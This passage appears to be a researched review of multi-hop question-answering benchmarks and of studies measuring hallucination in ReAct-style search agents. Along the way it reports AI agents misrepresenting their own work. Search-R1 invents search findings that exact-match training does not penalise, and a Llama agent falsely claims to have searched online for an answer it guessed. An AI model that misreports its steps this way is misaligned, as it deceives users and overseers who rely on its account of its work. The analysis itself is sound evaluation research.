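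On this dataset a single-hop model scored 8.7 F1 points lower than on HotpotQA, a modest improvement. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem with a small calculation. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, it completes k hops with probability p^k. A shortcut that works with probability r is therefore more reliable than completing the hops whenever r > p^k. With p = 0.9 and four hops, p^k is 0.66, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time succeeds more often than reasoning through all four hops.

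MuSiQue combines existing single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, designed to be hard to answer by skipping a hop. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" requires a reader to find that Giles died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound. To check that each hop depended on the one before it, MuSiQue removed the linking name from the later sub-question and generally discarded the pair of sub-questions if trained models could still find the answer. It also took distractors from paragraphs that answer other questions in the set, and kept sub-questions, answers and paragraphs from the training data out of the evaluation data.

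Trivedi and colleagues then trained deliberately handicapped models on 20,000 questions from each dataset. The table gives their answer F1, with human scores for comparison:

| Who answers, and from what | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with all the paragraphs | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model with the question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model with the paragraphs but no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
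| Model with the question but no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |

A model that was not given the question still scored 50.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, presumably because template questions leave few plausible answers in the text. The MuSiQue figures depend heavily on keeping the training and evaluation data separate. When Trivedi and colleagues split the questions at random instead, the score without the question rose from 3.4 to 69.5.

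MuSiQue also has a version with unanswerable questions. Each question appears twice in the same words, once with enough evidence and once without any of the paragraphs that contain the answer to one of the hops. A model earns points on the pair only if it judges correctly both times whether the evidence is sufficient. The best model's answer score fell from 52 to 35 under this rule. This is the closest measure in the three datasets to a test for hallucination, because a model that guesses on the unanswerable copy loses points.

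Recent papers tend to leave out the unanswerable questions. ReSearch, *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) all test on the 2,417 answerable development questions.

### Questions that spell out the search path

A question can require every hop and still reveal in its wording which hops to make. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) calls this path-hinting and gives the example "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" The agent has to find the brother, then the stepmother, then the husband, but it doesn't have to plan these steps because the question lays them out. Newer benchmarks such as BrowseComp avoid path-hinting but describe the answer through a list of distinctive attributes, which Song and colleagues regard as another kind of hint.

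WebDetective uses plain questions such as "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" One search would probably answer this on the open web, so the benchmark runs in an altered copy of Wikipedia that hides each name in the chain until the agent opens the page before it. The 200 questions passed three automatic checks and a human review. The automatic checks confirmed that a strong model could not answer from memory, could answer when given the whole chain of evidence, and could not answer when any link was missing.

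The criticism of HotpotQA seems fair, but it doesn't apply equally to all the older datasets. *ConRAG* (2026) notes that the inference questions in 2WikiMultihopQA, such as those asking for someone's paternal grandfather, also give no hint of the bridge, though they make up only about 4% of that dataset. WebDetective is also partly artificial, because it hides facts that an ordinary search would show. The conclusion of the Cornes chain doesn't necessarily follow either, because if the brothers shared only a mother, one brother's stepmother would not be married to the other's father.

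For the study of hallucination, the scoring is probably the more useful part of the proposal. Song and colleagues record whether the agent had the necessary evidence, from search or from memory, and then score separately how well it used that evidence and whether it abstained when it lacked it. They tested 25 models, all from 2025:

| Model | Correct answers | Had sufficient evidence | Score for using evidence (F1) | Score for appropriate abstention (F1) |
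|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0% | 71.0% | 49.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 79.0% | 49.6% | 8.9% |
| Grok-4 | 50.5% | 74.0% | 56.2% | 37.6% |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 13.5% | 54.5% | 19.5% | 54.0% |

GPT-5 and Grok-4 gave the same number of correct answers, but GPT-5 was much worse at abstaining when it lacked evidence. Accuracy scores alone would not show this difference. Abstention scores also need to be read alongside accuracy, because Doubao-1.6-Flash had the best abstention score of all 25 models but was nearly useless for answering questions.

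Song and colleagues also built a scaffold, EvidenceLoop, that stores each piece of evidence with a label and checks every claim in a proposed answer against it. With DeepSeek-R1, EvidenceLoop raised correct answers from 20% to 25%, while the abstention score fell from 18.8% to 18.0%. The test had 200 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of around six or seven points, so neither change is firm evidence of a real effect.

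### Agents trained to search

HotpotQA is still regularly used, often to test models trained with reinforcement learning to search. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested its agent on seven datasets, including all three described here. Because training rewarded only exact matches, the agent lost no reward for inventing a finding along the way if its final answer was right.

*R-Search* (2025), which describes a rival method, lists results for two versions of Search-R1:

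| Dataset | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 46.2 and 48.4 | 57.8 and 60.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 58.8 and 67.0 | 68.1 and 75.4 |
| MuSiQue | 24.4 and 25.8 | 32.9 and 36.2 |

The HotpotQA figures are well above the original ReAct score, but the model, search tool and training all changed. The low MuSiQue figures are consistent with its longer chains and stricter filtering. ReSearch differs in training only on MuSiQue questions, and then tests on the full development sets of all three benchmarks. It describes EM as too strict for agents that search freely and answer in ordinary language.

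By 2026, "ReAct on HotpotQA" could refer to quite different tasks, so scores from the following three papers can't be ranked together. *Track, Rank, Crack* compares ReAct, Reflexion and other scaffolds on all 7,405 development questions, but in the distractor setting, where the agent is given ten paragraphs per question. Yao and colleagues had their agent search Wikipedia instead. *KGCaRe* (2026) uses a sample of 500 questions, and that sample size alone gives a margin of error of about four points.

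Some builders of newer benchmarks have responded to the complaints about shortcuts by filtering their questions. *GTA* (2026), a set of tasks for web agents, rejects questions that only join two independent lookups with "and". *MTA-Agent* (2026) drops any question whose answer comes up in a single direct search. Both filters make it harder to reach the right answer by a shortcut, but neither checks whether an agent's intermediate statements are true.

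The scores for Search-R1, R-Search and ReSearch measure the final answer, so they are not hallucination rates. They cannot detect invented search findings like those Chandradevan and colleagues found in Search-R1's reasoning.

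## The hand-labelled comparison in the original ReAct study

Exact-match scores don't measure how often an agent invents things, so someone has to read the trajectories. Yao and colleagues did this in 2022 for 200 runs on HotpotQA, and the claim that a loop of reasoning and search reduces hallucination comes largely from their counts. For the model and questions they used, the difference was far too large to be chance. Some later accounts get the figures wrong, and the study can't show which part of ReAct was responsible for the difference.

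### The set-up and the scores

The agent was PaLM-540B with six worked examples in its prompt, the three Wikipedia actions and a limit of seven steps. Yao and colleagues found that neither more examples nor more steps improved the results. They deliberately made the search tool weak to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and to make the model work out in words what to look for next.

They also tested the methods on FEVER, a set of claims that a system has to mark as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to settle from it. All the scores below come from PaLM-540B:

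| Method | HotpotQA (EM, %) | FEVER (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency (vote over 21 chains) | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act-only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |

ReAct scored lower than direct-answer prompting on HotpotQA but higher on FEVER, where a false claim may differ from a true one in a single detail. For example, one claim said that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. The ReAct agent found the film's page, which gave the year as 2007, and labelled the claim as refuted. Chain-of-thought prompting affirmed the 2010 date and labelled the claim as supported.

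The two-point gap between ReAct and chain of thought on HotpotQA is small. On a random subset of 500 questions, ReAct with the same model scored 29.4, which equals chain of thought's score in the main comparison. GPT-3 scored 30.8 with ReAct on such a subset (the project's code page, *ReAct Prompting*, gives 30.4). The HotpotQA scores alone give little reason to choose ReAct over chain of thought.

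The comparison with the act-only agent is more favourable to ReAct. Both agents have the same tools, so the difference comes from the written thoughts, which added about two points on each dataset. They helped more in longer tasks. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of tasks in the simulated house and the act-only agent 45%. In a simulated online shop, the figures were 40% and 30%. These are success rates and don't measure how often the agents made false statements.

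### Two ways of combining search with memory

The two hybrids scored highest. One starts with the self-consistency vote and switches to ReAct if the leading answer has ten or fewer of the 21 votes, on the theory that scattered answers mean the model lacks the needed knowledge. It scored 0.8 points higher than the vote alone on HotpotQA and 4.2 points higher on FEVER.

The other hybrid uses the vote only if ReAct gives no answer within the step limit. It raised ReAct's HotpotQA score from 27.4 to 35.1, the best result from prompting but well below the 67.5 of the best system trained for the task. The advantage may not carry over to other models. In a short student reproduction with GPT-3.5-turbo, Cvijanović (2025) found that neither hybrid beat the vote alone on HotpotQA.

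The jump from 27.4 to 35.1 implies that at least 7.7% of plain ReAct runs ended without an answer, because this hybrid changes only those runs, all of which scored zero. If the vote was right on a third of those questions, as it was on the whole set, the share was about 23%. It could well be higher, since questions that the search fails to answer are probably harder than average. At the museum desk, such a run would annoy the visitor but give no false information. Some of ReAct's low hallucination rate may therefore come from failing to answer at all.

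### What the labels counted

Yao and colleagues took 50 runs with right answers and 50 with wrong answers from each of two methods, ReAct and chain of thought. Exact match decided which answers were right. They then read all 200 runs and labelled them by hand:

| Answer by exact match | Label | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Right | Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
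| Wrong | Reasoning error, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Wrong | Search returned nothing useful | 23% | Not applicable |
| Wrong | Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Wrong | Right answer in different words from the reference | 29% | 28% |

Chain of thought failed mainly through hallucination. One question asked when a scientific journal from an organisation in the Bronx first appeared. The model answered 1916 without naming the journal or the organisation, but the reference answer was 1909.

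ReAct mostly failed in ways other than hallucination. In one run, the agent had to find the middle name of an actress who appeared in *Hairspray* with nine named performers. It began searching for the nine one at a time, but it could not search for them all within its limit of seven steps. The agent also often repeated the same thought and action. Yao and colleagues suspected that this was partly caused by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. When a search returned nothing useful, the agent often failed to find a better query.

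More than a quarter of the answers marked wrong were essentially right. For example, chain-of-thought prompting produced "Psych" for a question about a television series, and the reference answer was "Psych is an American detective comedy-drama". If these answers counted as right, both methods would score just under 50%.

Three of the ReAct percentages for wrong answers are odd numbers, although in a sample of 50 runs they should all be even because each run counts for two percentage points. Counts of 24, 12 and 15 out of 51 runs would produce the published figures if somebody dropped the decimals, but that is only a guess. The discrepancy makes almost no difference to the comparison.

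A more serious problem is that "hallucination" covers different things in the two halves of the table. Runs with right answers have only two possible labels, so any flaw in the reasoning counts as a hallucination. In one of these runs, the model correctly dated Vanderbilt University to 1873 and Emory University to 1836, concluded that Vanderbilt came first, and then gave the right answer, "Emory University". It had got the comparison backwards but had not invented any dates. In another run, the model gave the correct birth years of two basketball players, 1987 and 1961, and concluded that the one born in 1987 was older. This was the same mistake, but it was labelled a reasoning error because the final answer was wrong.

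The published example of a hallucinated ReAct success is closer to the ordinary meaning of "hallucination". The question was which board game came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*. The agent's search for *San Marco* returned a district of Venice, and its search for *About Time* returned nothing. It then wrote that *About Time* is a 2013 film, concluded that *San Marco* came first, and was marked correct.

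### From 200 labelled runs to an overall rate

The sample contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but in the full test more than 70% of answers were wrong. To estimate the share of all runs with a hallucination, each half has to count in proportion to how often it occurs. If A is the accuracy, and h_right and h_wrong are the hallucination rates among right and wrong answers, then

h = A · h_right + (1 − A) · h_wrong

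For the two methods this gives

chain of thought: 0.294 × 0.14 + 0.706 × 0.56 ≈ 0.44

ReAct: 0.274 × 0.06 + 0.726 × 0 ≈ 0.016

By these labels, about 44% of chain-of-thought runs contained a hallucination, compared with 1.6% of ReAct runs. These overall rates give a fairer comparison than either half of the table because they cover the same set of questions for both methods. The halves do not, since the two methods did not fail on the same questions.

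The estimates depend on where the line falls between a hallucination and a reasoning error. If reasoning errors counted as hallucinations in the wrong answers, as they do in the right ones, the rates would be about 55% for the chain of thought and 36% for ReAct. That surely overstates ReAct's rate, since an agent that repeats a search has not stated anything false. But if even one in ten of ReAct's reasoning errors contained a false statement, its overall rate would triple to about 5%.

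Nobody labelled the hybrids, but the one with the best HotpotQA score probably hallucinates more than plain ReAct, because it answers from memory when the search has failed. If 23% of runs switch to the chain-of-thought vote, and the winning chains hallucinate at the overall chain-of-thought rate of 44%, about 12% of the hybrid's runs would contain a hallucination, against 1.6% for plain ReAct. Exact match would show only the 7.7-point gain. Choosing a scaffold by that score therefore rewards guessing, which is the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe.

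### How much 50 runs can show

The true hallucination rate could be above zero even though none appeared in 50 wrong answers. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 50 independent runs is (1 − p)^50, which is still 5% at p = 0.058. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for drug trials where no patient has the side effect. With no events in n cases, the upper 95% limit is about 3/n, or 6% for 50 runs. A standard two-sided interval allows only 2.5% above the limit, which raises it to 7.1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that the exact calculation has the advantage of working for any such percentage.

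A rate of 7% among wrong answers would still be far below 56%. The difference among right answers is much less certain. The percentages there come from 3 runs out of 50 for ReAct and 7 out of 50 for the chain of thought. If the two methods had the same true rate, a gap at least this large would occur about 32% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so the difference is not statistically significant.

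The overall comparison holds despite these uncertainties. With both ReAct rates at the top of their 95% intervals and both chain-of-thought rates at the bottom, the overall rates would be about 10% for ReAct and 31% for chain-of-thought. The gap would be that small only if all four samples erred in ReAct's favour, so sampling error is not the main worry about this study.

The smaller, uncertain difference matters in practice because developers often train models on runs that ended in a right answer. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 such ReAct trajectories. If hallucinations were as common there as in the hand-labelled sample, about 180 of those trajectories contained one, and a chain-of-thought set of the same size would contain about 420.

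ReAct gained most from the fine-tuning. It had been the worst of the four prompting methods on the 8- and 62-billion-parameter models, but after fine-tuning, the 62-billion-parameter model using ReAct beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B. Yao and colleagues argue that training on direct answers or chains of thought teaches a model to memorise facts that may be false, while training on ReAct runs teaches it how to look facts up. Their scores fit this explanation, but they did not label the fine-tuned models' runs for hallucination.

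### "From 56% to 6%"

Hallucination appeared in 56% of the chain of thought's wrong answers, 14% of its right answers and about 44% of all its runs. For ReAct, the shares were 0%, 6% and about 1.6%. A common summary of the study, that ReAct cut hallucination from 56% to 6%, compares the chain of thought's wrong answers with ReAct's right answers. Awesome Paper Notes, a website of paper summaries, describes the drop as a fall in "the HotpotQA hallucination rate".

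The same summary also gives plain ReAct the hybrid's score of 35.1, which makes ReAct seem more accurate than self-consistency when it was less accurate. Its breakdown of ReAct's failures adds up to only 50%. A blog post, *ReAct: When Language Models Learn to Think and Do*, comes closer by giving 56% and roughly 0%, both measured among wrong answers. However, it presents them as each method's overall hallucination rate, as if chain of thought hallucinated in 56% of all its runs.

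### What the study leaves open

The labels for wrong answers add up to 100% for chain of thought and 99% for ReAct, so each failed run apparently received only one label. A ReAct run that included a false statement and then got stuck repeating a search could appear only as a reasoning error. ReAct's 0% for hallucination means that no failed run was given that label, though some of the thoughts in those runs may still have been false.

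One of the published examples raises this doubt. The agent had to give the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. It searched for the game and later for the psychologist Amos Tversky, then answered "Israeli". The reference answer was "Israel-American", and the study labelled the run as a right answer in different words. But researchers usually trace the game to work by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, not Tversky. The published version of the run leaves out some steps, so a page may have led the agent to Tversky. If no page did, the agent hallucinated in a failed ReAct run.

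ReAct agents can produce false thoughts. In one failed run in the simulated house, Yao and colleagues deleted a hallucinated sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed the task. Because they made both changes at once, the example doesn't show how much the false sentence contributed to the failure.

The labels also put factual and faithfulness hallucinations in one category. An agent with a search tool can still misstate a page it has retrieved, a problem that later work such as *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (2025) tries to reduce by changing how the model selects its words.

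The study's largest gap is its choice of which methods to label. Unlike chain of thought, ReAct has access to Wikipedia and works in a loop that lets each result shape the next query. Yao and colleagues did not test single-shot retrieval, which would have supplied outside text without the loop, and they did not label the direct or act-only runs. The fall from 44% to 1.6% could therefore come almost entirely from access to Wikipedia.

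Labels for the act-only runs would have helped separate the effect of search from that of the written thoughts. For the *Reign Over Me* claim, the act-only agent ran the same search as the ReAct agent and then answered that Wikipedia supported the date of 2010, which suggests that search alone is not always enough.

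## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Separating the effect of ReAct's loop from the effect of Wikipedia access requires running one model on the same questions under several scaffolds. Experiments that do this have mostly used small models, and most count wrong answers without checking the runs for invented facts. Their results are much less favourable to ReAct than the 2022 labels are.

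### Single-shot retrieval compared with a loop

In *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents*, Murphy and colleagues compared three scaffolds on two small open models, Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B. The scaffolds were direct prompting, single-shot retrieval of one paragraph, and ReAct with the same search engine. Each model answered 500 questions from each dataset, with these average F1 scores:

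| Model and scaffold | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, direct | 20.3 | 28.4 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, single-shot retrieval | 27.0 | 21.0 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, ReAct | 19.5 | 43.1 | 10.3 |
| Llama3-8B, direct | 28.9 | 33.5 | 12.3 |
| Llama3-8B, single-shot retrieval | 39.5 | 35.7 | 15.0 |
| Llama3-8B, ReAct | 34.7 | 54.6 | 11.7 |

ReAct was far ahead on 2WikiMultihopQA with both models. On HotpotQA it scored below single-shot retrieval with both, and with Qwen it did no better than a model that had no evidence at all. (The 21.0 for Qwen may be too low. The same number appears among the exact-match results, and F1 is normally higher than exact match.)

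On HotpotQA, Qwen gave fewer correct answers with the loop than with the single search, but poor searching does not explain this. The loop retrieved a paragraph containing the reference answer for 44.3% of the questions, and the single search did so for 27.8%. For Llama, Murphy and colleagues suspect that the model relied on what it remembered from training, since it scored 28.9 without any retrieved text.

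### Runs that break the required format

A ReAct scaffold is a program that reads the model's output and recognises an action only in an exact form, such as finish[answer]. Murphy and colleagues' scaffold stopped any run that departed from the format. Only 47.9% of Qwen's HotpotQA runs reached a finish action, compared with 62.2% of Llama's.

The unfinished runs presumably scored zero, even if the model had already worked out the answer. In that case, Qwen's finished runs averaged 19.5 / 0.479, or about 40.7, well above the 27.0 for single-shot retrieval. This calculation favors ReAct, because runs on easy questions are probably more likely to finish. Still, formatting could account for the whole gap between ReAct and single-shot retrieval. An agent that omits "finish" gets the same F1 as one that invents an answer sharing no words with the reference, even though it has not hallucinated.

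Murphy and colleagues then tried three ways of changing how the model picks each word, without changing its weights or the prompt. The largest gain came from DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, which raised Qwen's HotpotQA score from 19.5 to 32.6. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a program can read off a prediction of the next word from an early layer as well as from the last one. In simplified form, DoLa scores each candidate word x by how much its probability grows between the two:

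score(x) = log p_late(x) − log p_early(x)

DoLa is based on the assumption that factual knowledge has more influence on the later layers. If "9,000" is fairly likely at both the earlier layer and the last layer, and "7,000" becomes likely only in the last layer, DoLa favours "7,000". The formula treats the retrieved page the same as the rest of the prompt.

Context-aware decoding (CAD) does. It computes each word's probability with and without the retrieved text, and favours words that the text makes more likely:

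score(x) = (1 + α) log p(x | with the text) − α log p(x | without it)

Suppose Iris, the museum's assistant, has the right article open but still gives "9,000" a probability of 50% and "7,000" only 40%. Without the article, the probabilities would be 60% and 5%. Ordinary decoding picks 9,000. With α = 1, CAD picks 7,000, because the article made 7,000 eight times as likely and 9,000 slightly less likely. The third method, DeCoRe, compares the model with a copy in which the parts that retrieve information from the context are switched off.

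For Qwen on HotpotQA, all three methods raised both the F1 score and the share of runs that finished. The last column of this table divides one by the other, again assuming that unfinished runs scored zero:

| Decoding method | F1, all runs | Runs that finished | F1 per finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 47.9% | 40.7 |
| CAD | 28.5 | 74.5% | 38.3 |
| DoLa | 32.6 | 68.2% | 47.8 |
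| DeCoRe | 26.7 | 68.2% | 39.1 |

On these figures, all of CAD's gain and 8 to 10 points of DoLa's 13-point gain came from finishing more runs. The range for DoLa depends on which of the two changes is counted first. But the extra finished runs may have been on harder questions, which would lower the average per finished run and hide a real improvement in faithfulness.

The two kinds of error can also occur in the same run. One question asked for the paternal grandfather of Pepin of Herstal, a Frankish ruler. The retrieved text implied that the grandfather was Ansegisel's father. With standard decoding, the model wrote that the grandfather was Ansegisel himself, a faithfulness hallucination, and then left this answer in its thought without a finish action. With CAD, it read the text correctly and searched for Ansegisel's father. Murphy and colleagues report fewer factual mistakes in the runs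 they read, but they did not count the mistakes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better faithfulness.

The gains also depended on the model and the scaffold. With Llama on HotpotQA, DoLa changed the score by only one point. CAD lowered it from 34.7 to 27.0, and the share of finished runs fell from 62.2% to 50.6%. With single-shot retrieval, DoLa lowered Qwen's HotpotQA score from 27.0 to 20.2. Murphy and colleagues point out that the single search usually missed the answer, so sticking closely to the retrieved paragraph did not help.

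Larger models can fail on format too. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) reports that GPT-4o completed none of its tasks in the simulated house because it put explanations before its commands, and the program that read the commands could not interpret them. The score therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o was unable to do the tasks. A more forgiving program might have solved the problem, but Bhambri and colleagues wanted to hold every model to the same standard.

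### Inserted search results and tool-calling agents

An older study, *Investigating the Role of Prompting and External Tools in Hallucination Rates* (Barkley and van der Merwe, 2024), compared inserting search results into the prompt with giving the model tools to call. The experiments used small Llama models on one graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Every wrong answer counted as a hallucination, including arithmetic slips, but a right answer with an invented source did not.

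The prompting tests included 1,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. In the control condition, the model simply answered. One alternative searched the web with the question and pasted the results into the prompt. Other methods let the model decline to answer. A contradiction check took five answers and abstained if any two disagreed. A verification method asked the model a follow-up question and abstained if the reply contradicted its first answer.

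| Method (TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B) | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 617 | 383 | 0 |
| Web results inserted | 676 | 324 | 0 |
| Verification question | 484 | 214 | 302 |
| Contradiction check, temperature 0.2 | 574 | 246 | 181 |
| Contradiction check, temperature 0.8 | 471 | 100 | 429 |

Of these methods, only inserting search results produced both more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The contradiction check prevented more errors but also lost right answers. At temperature 0.8, it gave 300 fewer wrong answers and 129 fewer right ones than the control at the same temperature. This version had the highest accuracy, 82.5%, because Barkley and van der Merwe calculated accuracy only over the questions a method answered. It got fewer than half of the 1,000 questions right.

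The agent tests used a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, because the first one did not support tool calls. The "chain" agent made one round of tool calls and then answered. The ReAct agent could keep calling tools. Both had Wikipedia, a web search engine and a Python interpreter. The table gives wrong answers per 1,000 questions on TriviaQA, on GSM8K (school maths problems) and on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects):

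| Agent (Llama-3.1-8B) | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no tools | 321 | 165 | 330 |
| Chain | 388 | 361 | 392 |
| ReAct | 396 | 398 | 381 |
| ReAct with web search only | 331 | Not tested | Not tested |

Both agents did worse than the control on every benchmark, and on the maths problems they made more than twice as many errors. The TriviaQA results suggest that the selection of tools caused more errors than the loop did. With all three tools, ReAct made 75 more errors than the control, which made 321. With web search alone, it made only 10 more, a difference that could be due to chance.

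In one run, the extra tools led the model to invent a search. The task was to name a seaweed that grows up to 100 metres long and is farmed for its alginates. The model tried to reach Wikipedia through the Python interpreter and got an error. It then answered "Kelp" and falsely claimed to have found the answer by searching online. Kelp is correct, so counting wrong answers would not detect the invented search.

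The 324 errors with inserted search results and ReAct's 396 are not directly comparable, because the two sets of tests used different models. Llama-3.1-8B made only 321 errors without any tools. It is fairer to compare each method with its own control. At temperature 0.5, which both sets of tests included, inserting search results reduced the number of errors by 71, while using the three-tool ReAct agent increased it by 75.

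### What the worked examples contribute

Bhambri and colleagues asked whether the thoughts in ReAct's worked examples improved performance, or whether the model mostly copied an example that resembled its task. They used the simulated house, which has six types of task, such as putting an object somewhere or heating it first. For each task, the original prompt gave two examples of the same type.

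They edited the examples in several ways. One version moved all the thoughts to the beginning of the run. Another replaced them with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. A third left the thoughts alone but took both examples from a different type of task. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Model | Act-only | ReAct | Thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Examples of another task type |
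|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

Changing the type of example lowered every model's score to single digits. Moving the thoughts to the start helped the three OpenAI models, so alternating between thought and action was not necessary. GPT-4 did best by a wide margin with the thoughts deleted, the opposite of what Yao and colleagues found with PaLM. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that ReAct's success at planning comes from the similarity between the examples and the task.

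The model also learns from examples which commands exist, so it may fail to heat food because it has never seen the command for heating. But missing commands can't explain every failure. Heating an object includes picking it up and putting it down, yet GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate on simple placing tasks fell from 18% to 0% when its examples were of heating. When its examples showed how to place one object and the task was to place two, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%.

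The claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters has weaker support. With placebo thoughts, Claude 3 Opus completed 18 of 60 tasks instead of 34, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The paper's second test, in a simulated online shop, does not settle the question, because success rates were 8% or lower with every version of the prompt. Yao and colleagues had reported a 40% success rate for ReAct in that shop, and Bhambri and colleagues could not obtain the exact queries used in 2022.

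None of these tests involved question answering, where there are reasons to expect a smaller effect. A question-answering agent needs only two or three commands, and every example shows most of them. It also uses its thoughts differently, to turn one search result into the next query. But similarity to the examples could still matter. The example questions printed in Murphy and colleagues' paper follow the style of 2WikiMultihopQA, such as asking which of two films has the older director. ReAct had its large lead on that dataset, and both models finished the largest share of their runs there. This is only weak evidence, because the search was also easier on that dataset, where the collection contained only paragraphs that came with the questions.

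If examples matter this much, a benchmark score will overstate how well an agent handles unfamiliar requests. Iris might do well on geography questions that require two articles, like the examples in its prompt, but badly when a visitor asks it to check a list of ten dates.

### Retries and self-checks

Reflexion lets an agent criticise a failed attempt and try again. Shinn and colleagues report that it improved accuracy by 20% on 100 HotpotQA questions. However, the agent learned after each attempt whether its answer was right. It kept right answers and retried wrong ones until it had failed a question three times in a row. It never saw the reference answer, but knowing that an answer is wrong is a large hint, especially on a yes/no question.

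Without the written criticism, agents that retried the questions they had failed solved none of them, even with some randomness in their output. When the model already had the right paragraphs, writing a criticism added 8 percentage points beyond the gain from seeing its previous attempt. So reflection can help an agent that knows it has failed, but noticing a false answer unaided is a different ability.

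*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) tested the two separately. GPT-3.5 reviewed and revised its own answers, either with the correct labels telling it when to stop or with no outside information:

| Benchmark | First answer | Revised, with labels | Revised once, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 |
| CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 |

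When labels show which answers are wrong, self-correction can only raise the score, because the model never revises a right answer. Without labels, GPT-3.5 changed so many right answers to wrong ones that it lost about half of its score on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Barkley and van der Merwe found a smaller drop on MMLU. They had one copy of Llama-3-8B mark another's answer like a teacher, and errors per 1,000 questions rose from 332 to 355 at the lowest temperature and from 333 to 383 at the highest. The model often just adopted the marker's verdict. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that models have more trouble finding their mistakes than fixing them.

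Self-checking can also trap a model in a loop. *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) tested ReAct with an added checklist that made the model review its assumptions and direction every three steps. In some runs the model reached an answer, then repeatedly checked and restated it until it had used up its output allowance. This happened in 4 of 60 runs (7%) with Qwen2.5-72B and 14 of 60 (23%) with Llama-3.3-70B, but almost never with plain ReAct or direct prompting.

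The checks that did end were rarely useful. Huang examined 100 of these from Qwen, and 90 were boilerplate reporting no problems. Across all 120 runs, checking changed only one answer, which was wrong both before and after. So c, the error model's chance of repairing a false fact, was close to zero. The experiment had only ten problems from each of six task types, so it can't measure c precisely, but it would probably have shown a large benefit if there were one.

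Huang's larger test covered 300 problems per model, including maths, logic and household planning. Averaged over the two models, direct prompting scored 15.0%, ReAct 14.2%, a scaffold that critiques and rewrites its answer 13.4%, and Reflexion 19.2%. Reflexion again had feedback from outside the model, and its lead also depends on the scoring method. Under another method in the same paper, direct prompting scores about 27% and Reflexion leads it by only one point. Huang obtained bigger gains by using ordinary code, rather than the model, to run the calculations and reject malformed output.

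### Newer comparisons with stronger models

Format failure seems to be less of a problem for larger models. In Huang's small test, 98% of Qwen2.5-72B's ReAct runs and 95% of Llama-3.3-70B's ended with a final answer, compared with about half to two-thirds of the small models' HotpotQA runs. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough. Many current models also need no worked examples, so they avoid the weakness Bhambri and colleagues found. A similar weakness could appear if an agent's real tasks differ from those in its training.

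Some evidence also suggests that stronger models benefit more from a loop. In *SupChain-Bench* (2026), a test of supply-chain tasks, ReAct with a single attempt of at most ten steps beat a baseline with five attempts for nearly every model. The gains were especially large for Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A loop that makes a small model worse can therefore help a large one, at least in completing tasks.

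The weak results for self-checking generalize better. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared plain ReAct with two extended versions on four commercial models from two providers. One added a memory of written reflections, and the other used a second call to the same model to review each proposed action. An invalid action ended the attempt, so the agents could not retry after a failure, which Reflexion normally allows. After correction for multiple comparisons, neither addition changed the success rate by a statistically significant amount on any model, though a small benefit is still possible.

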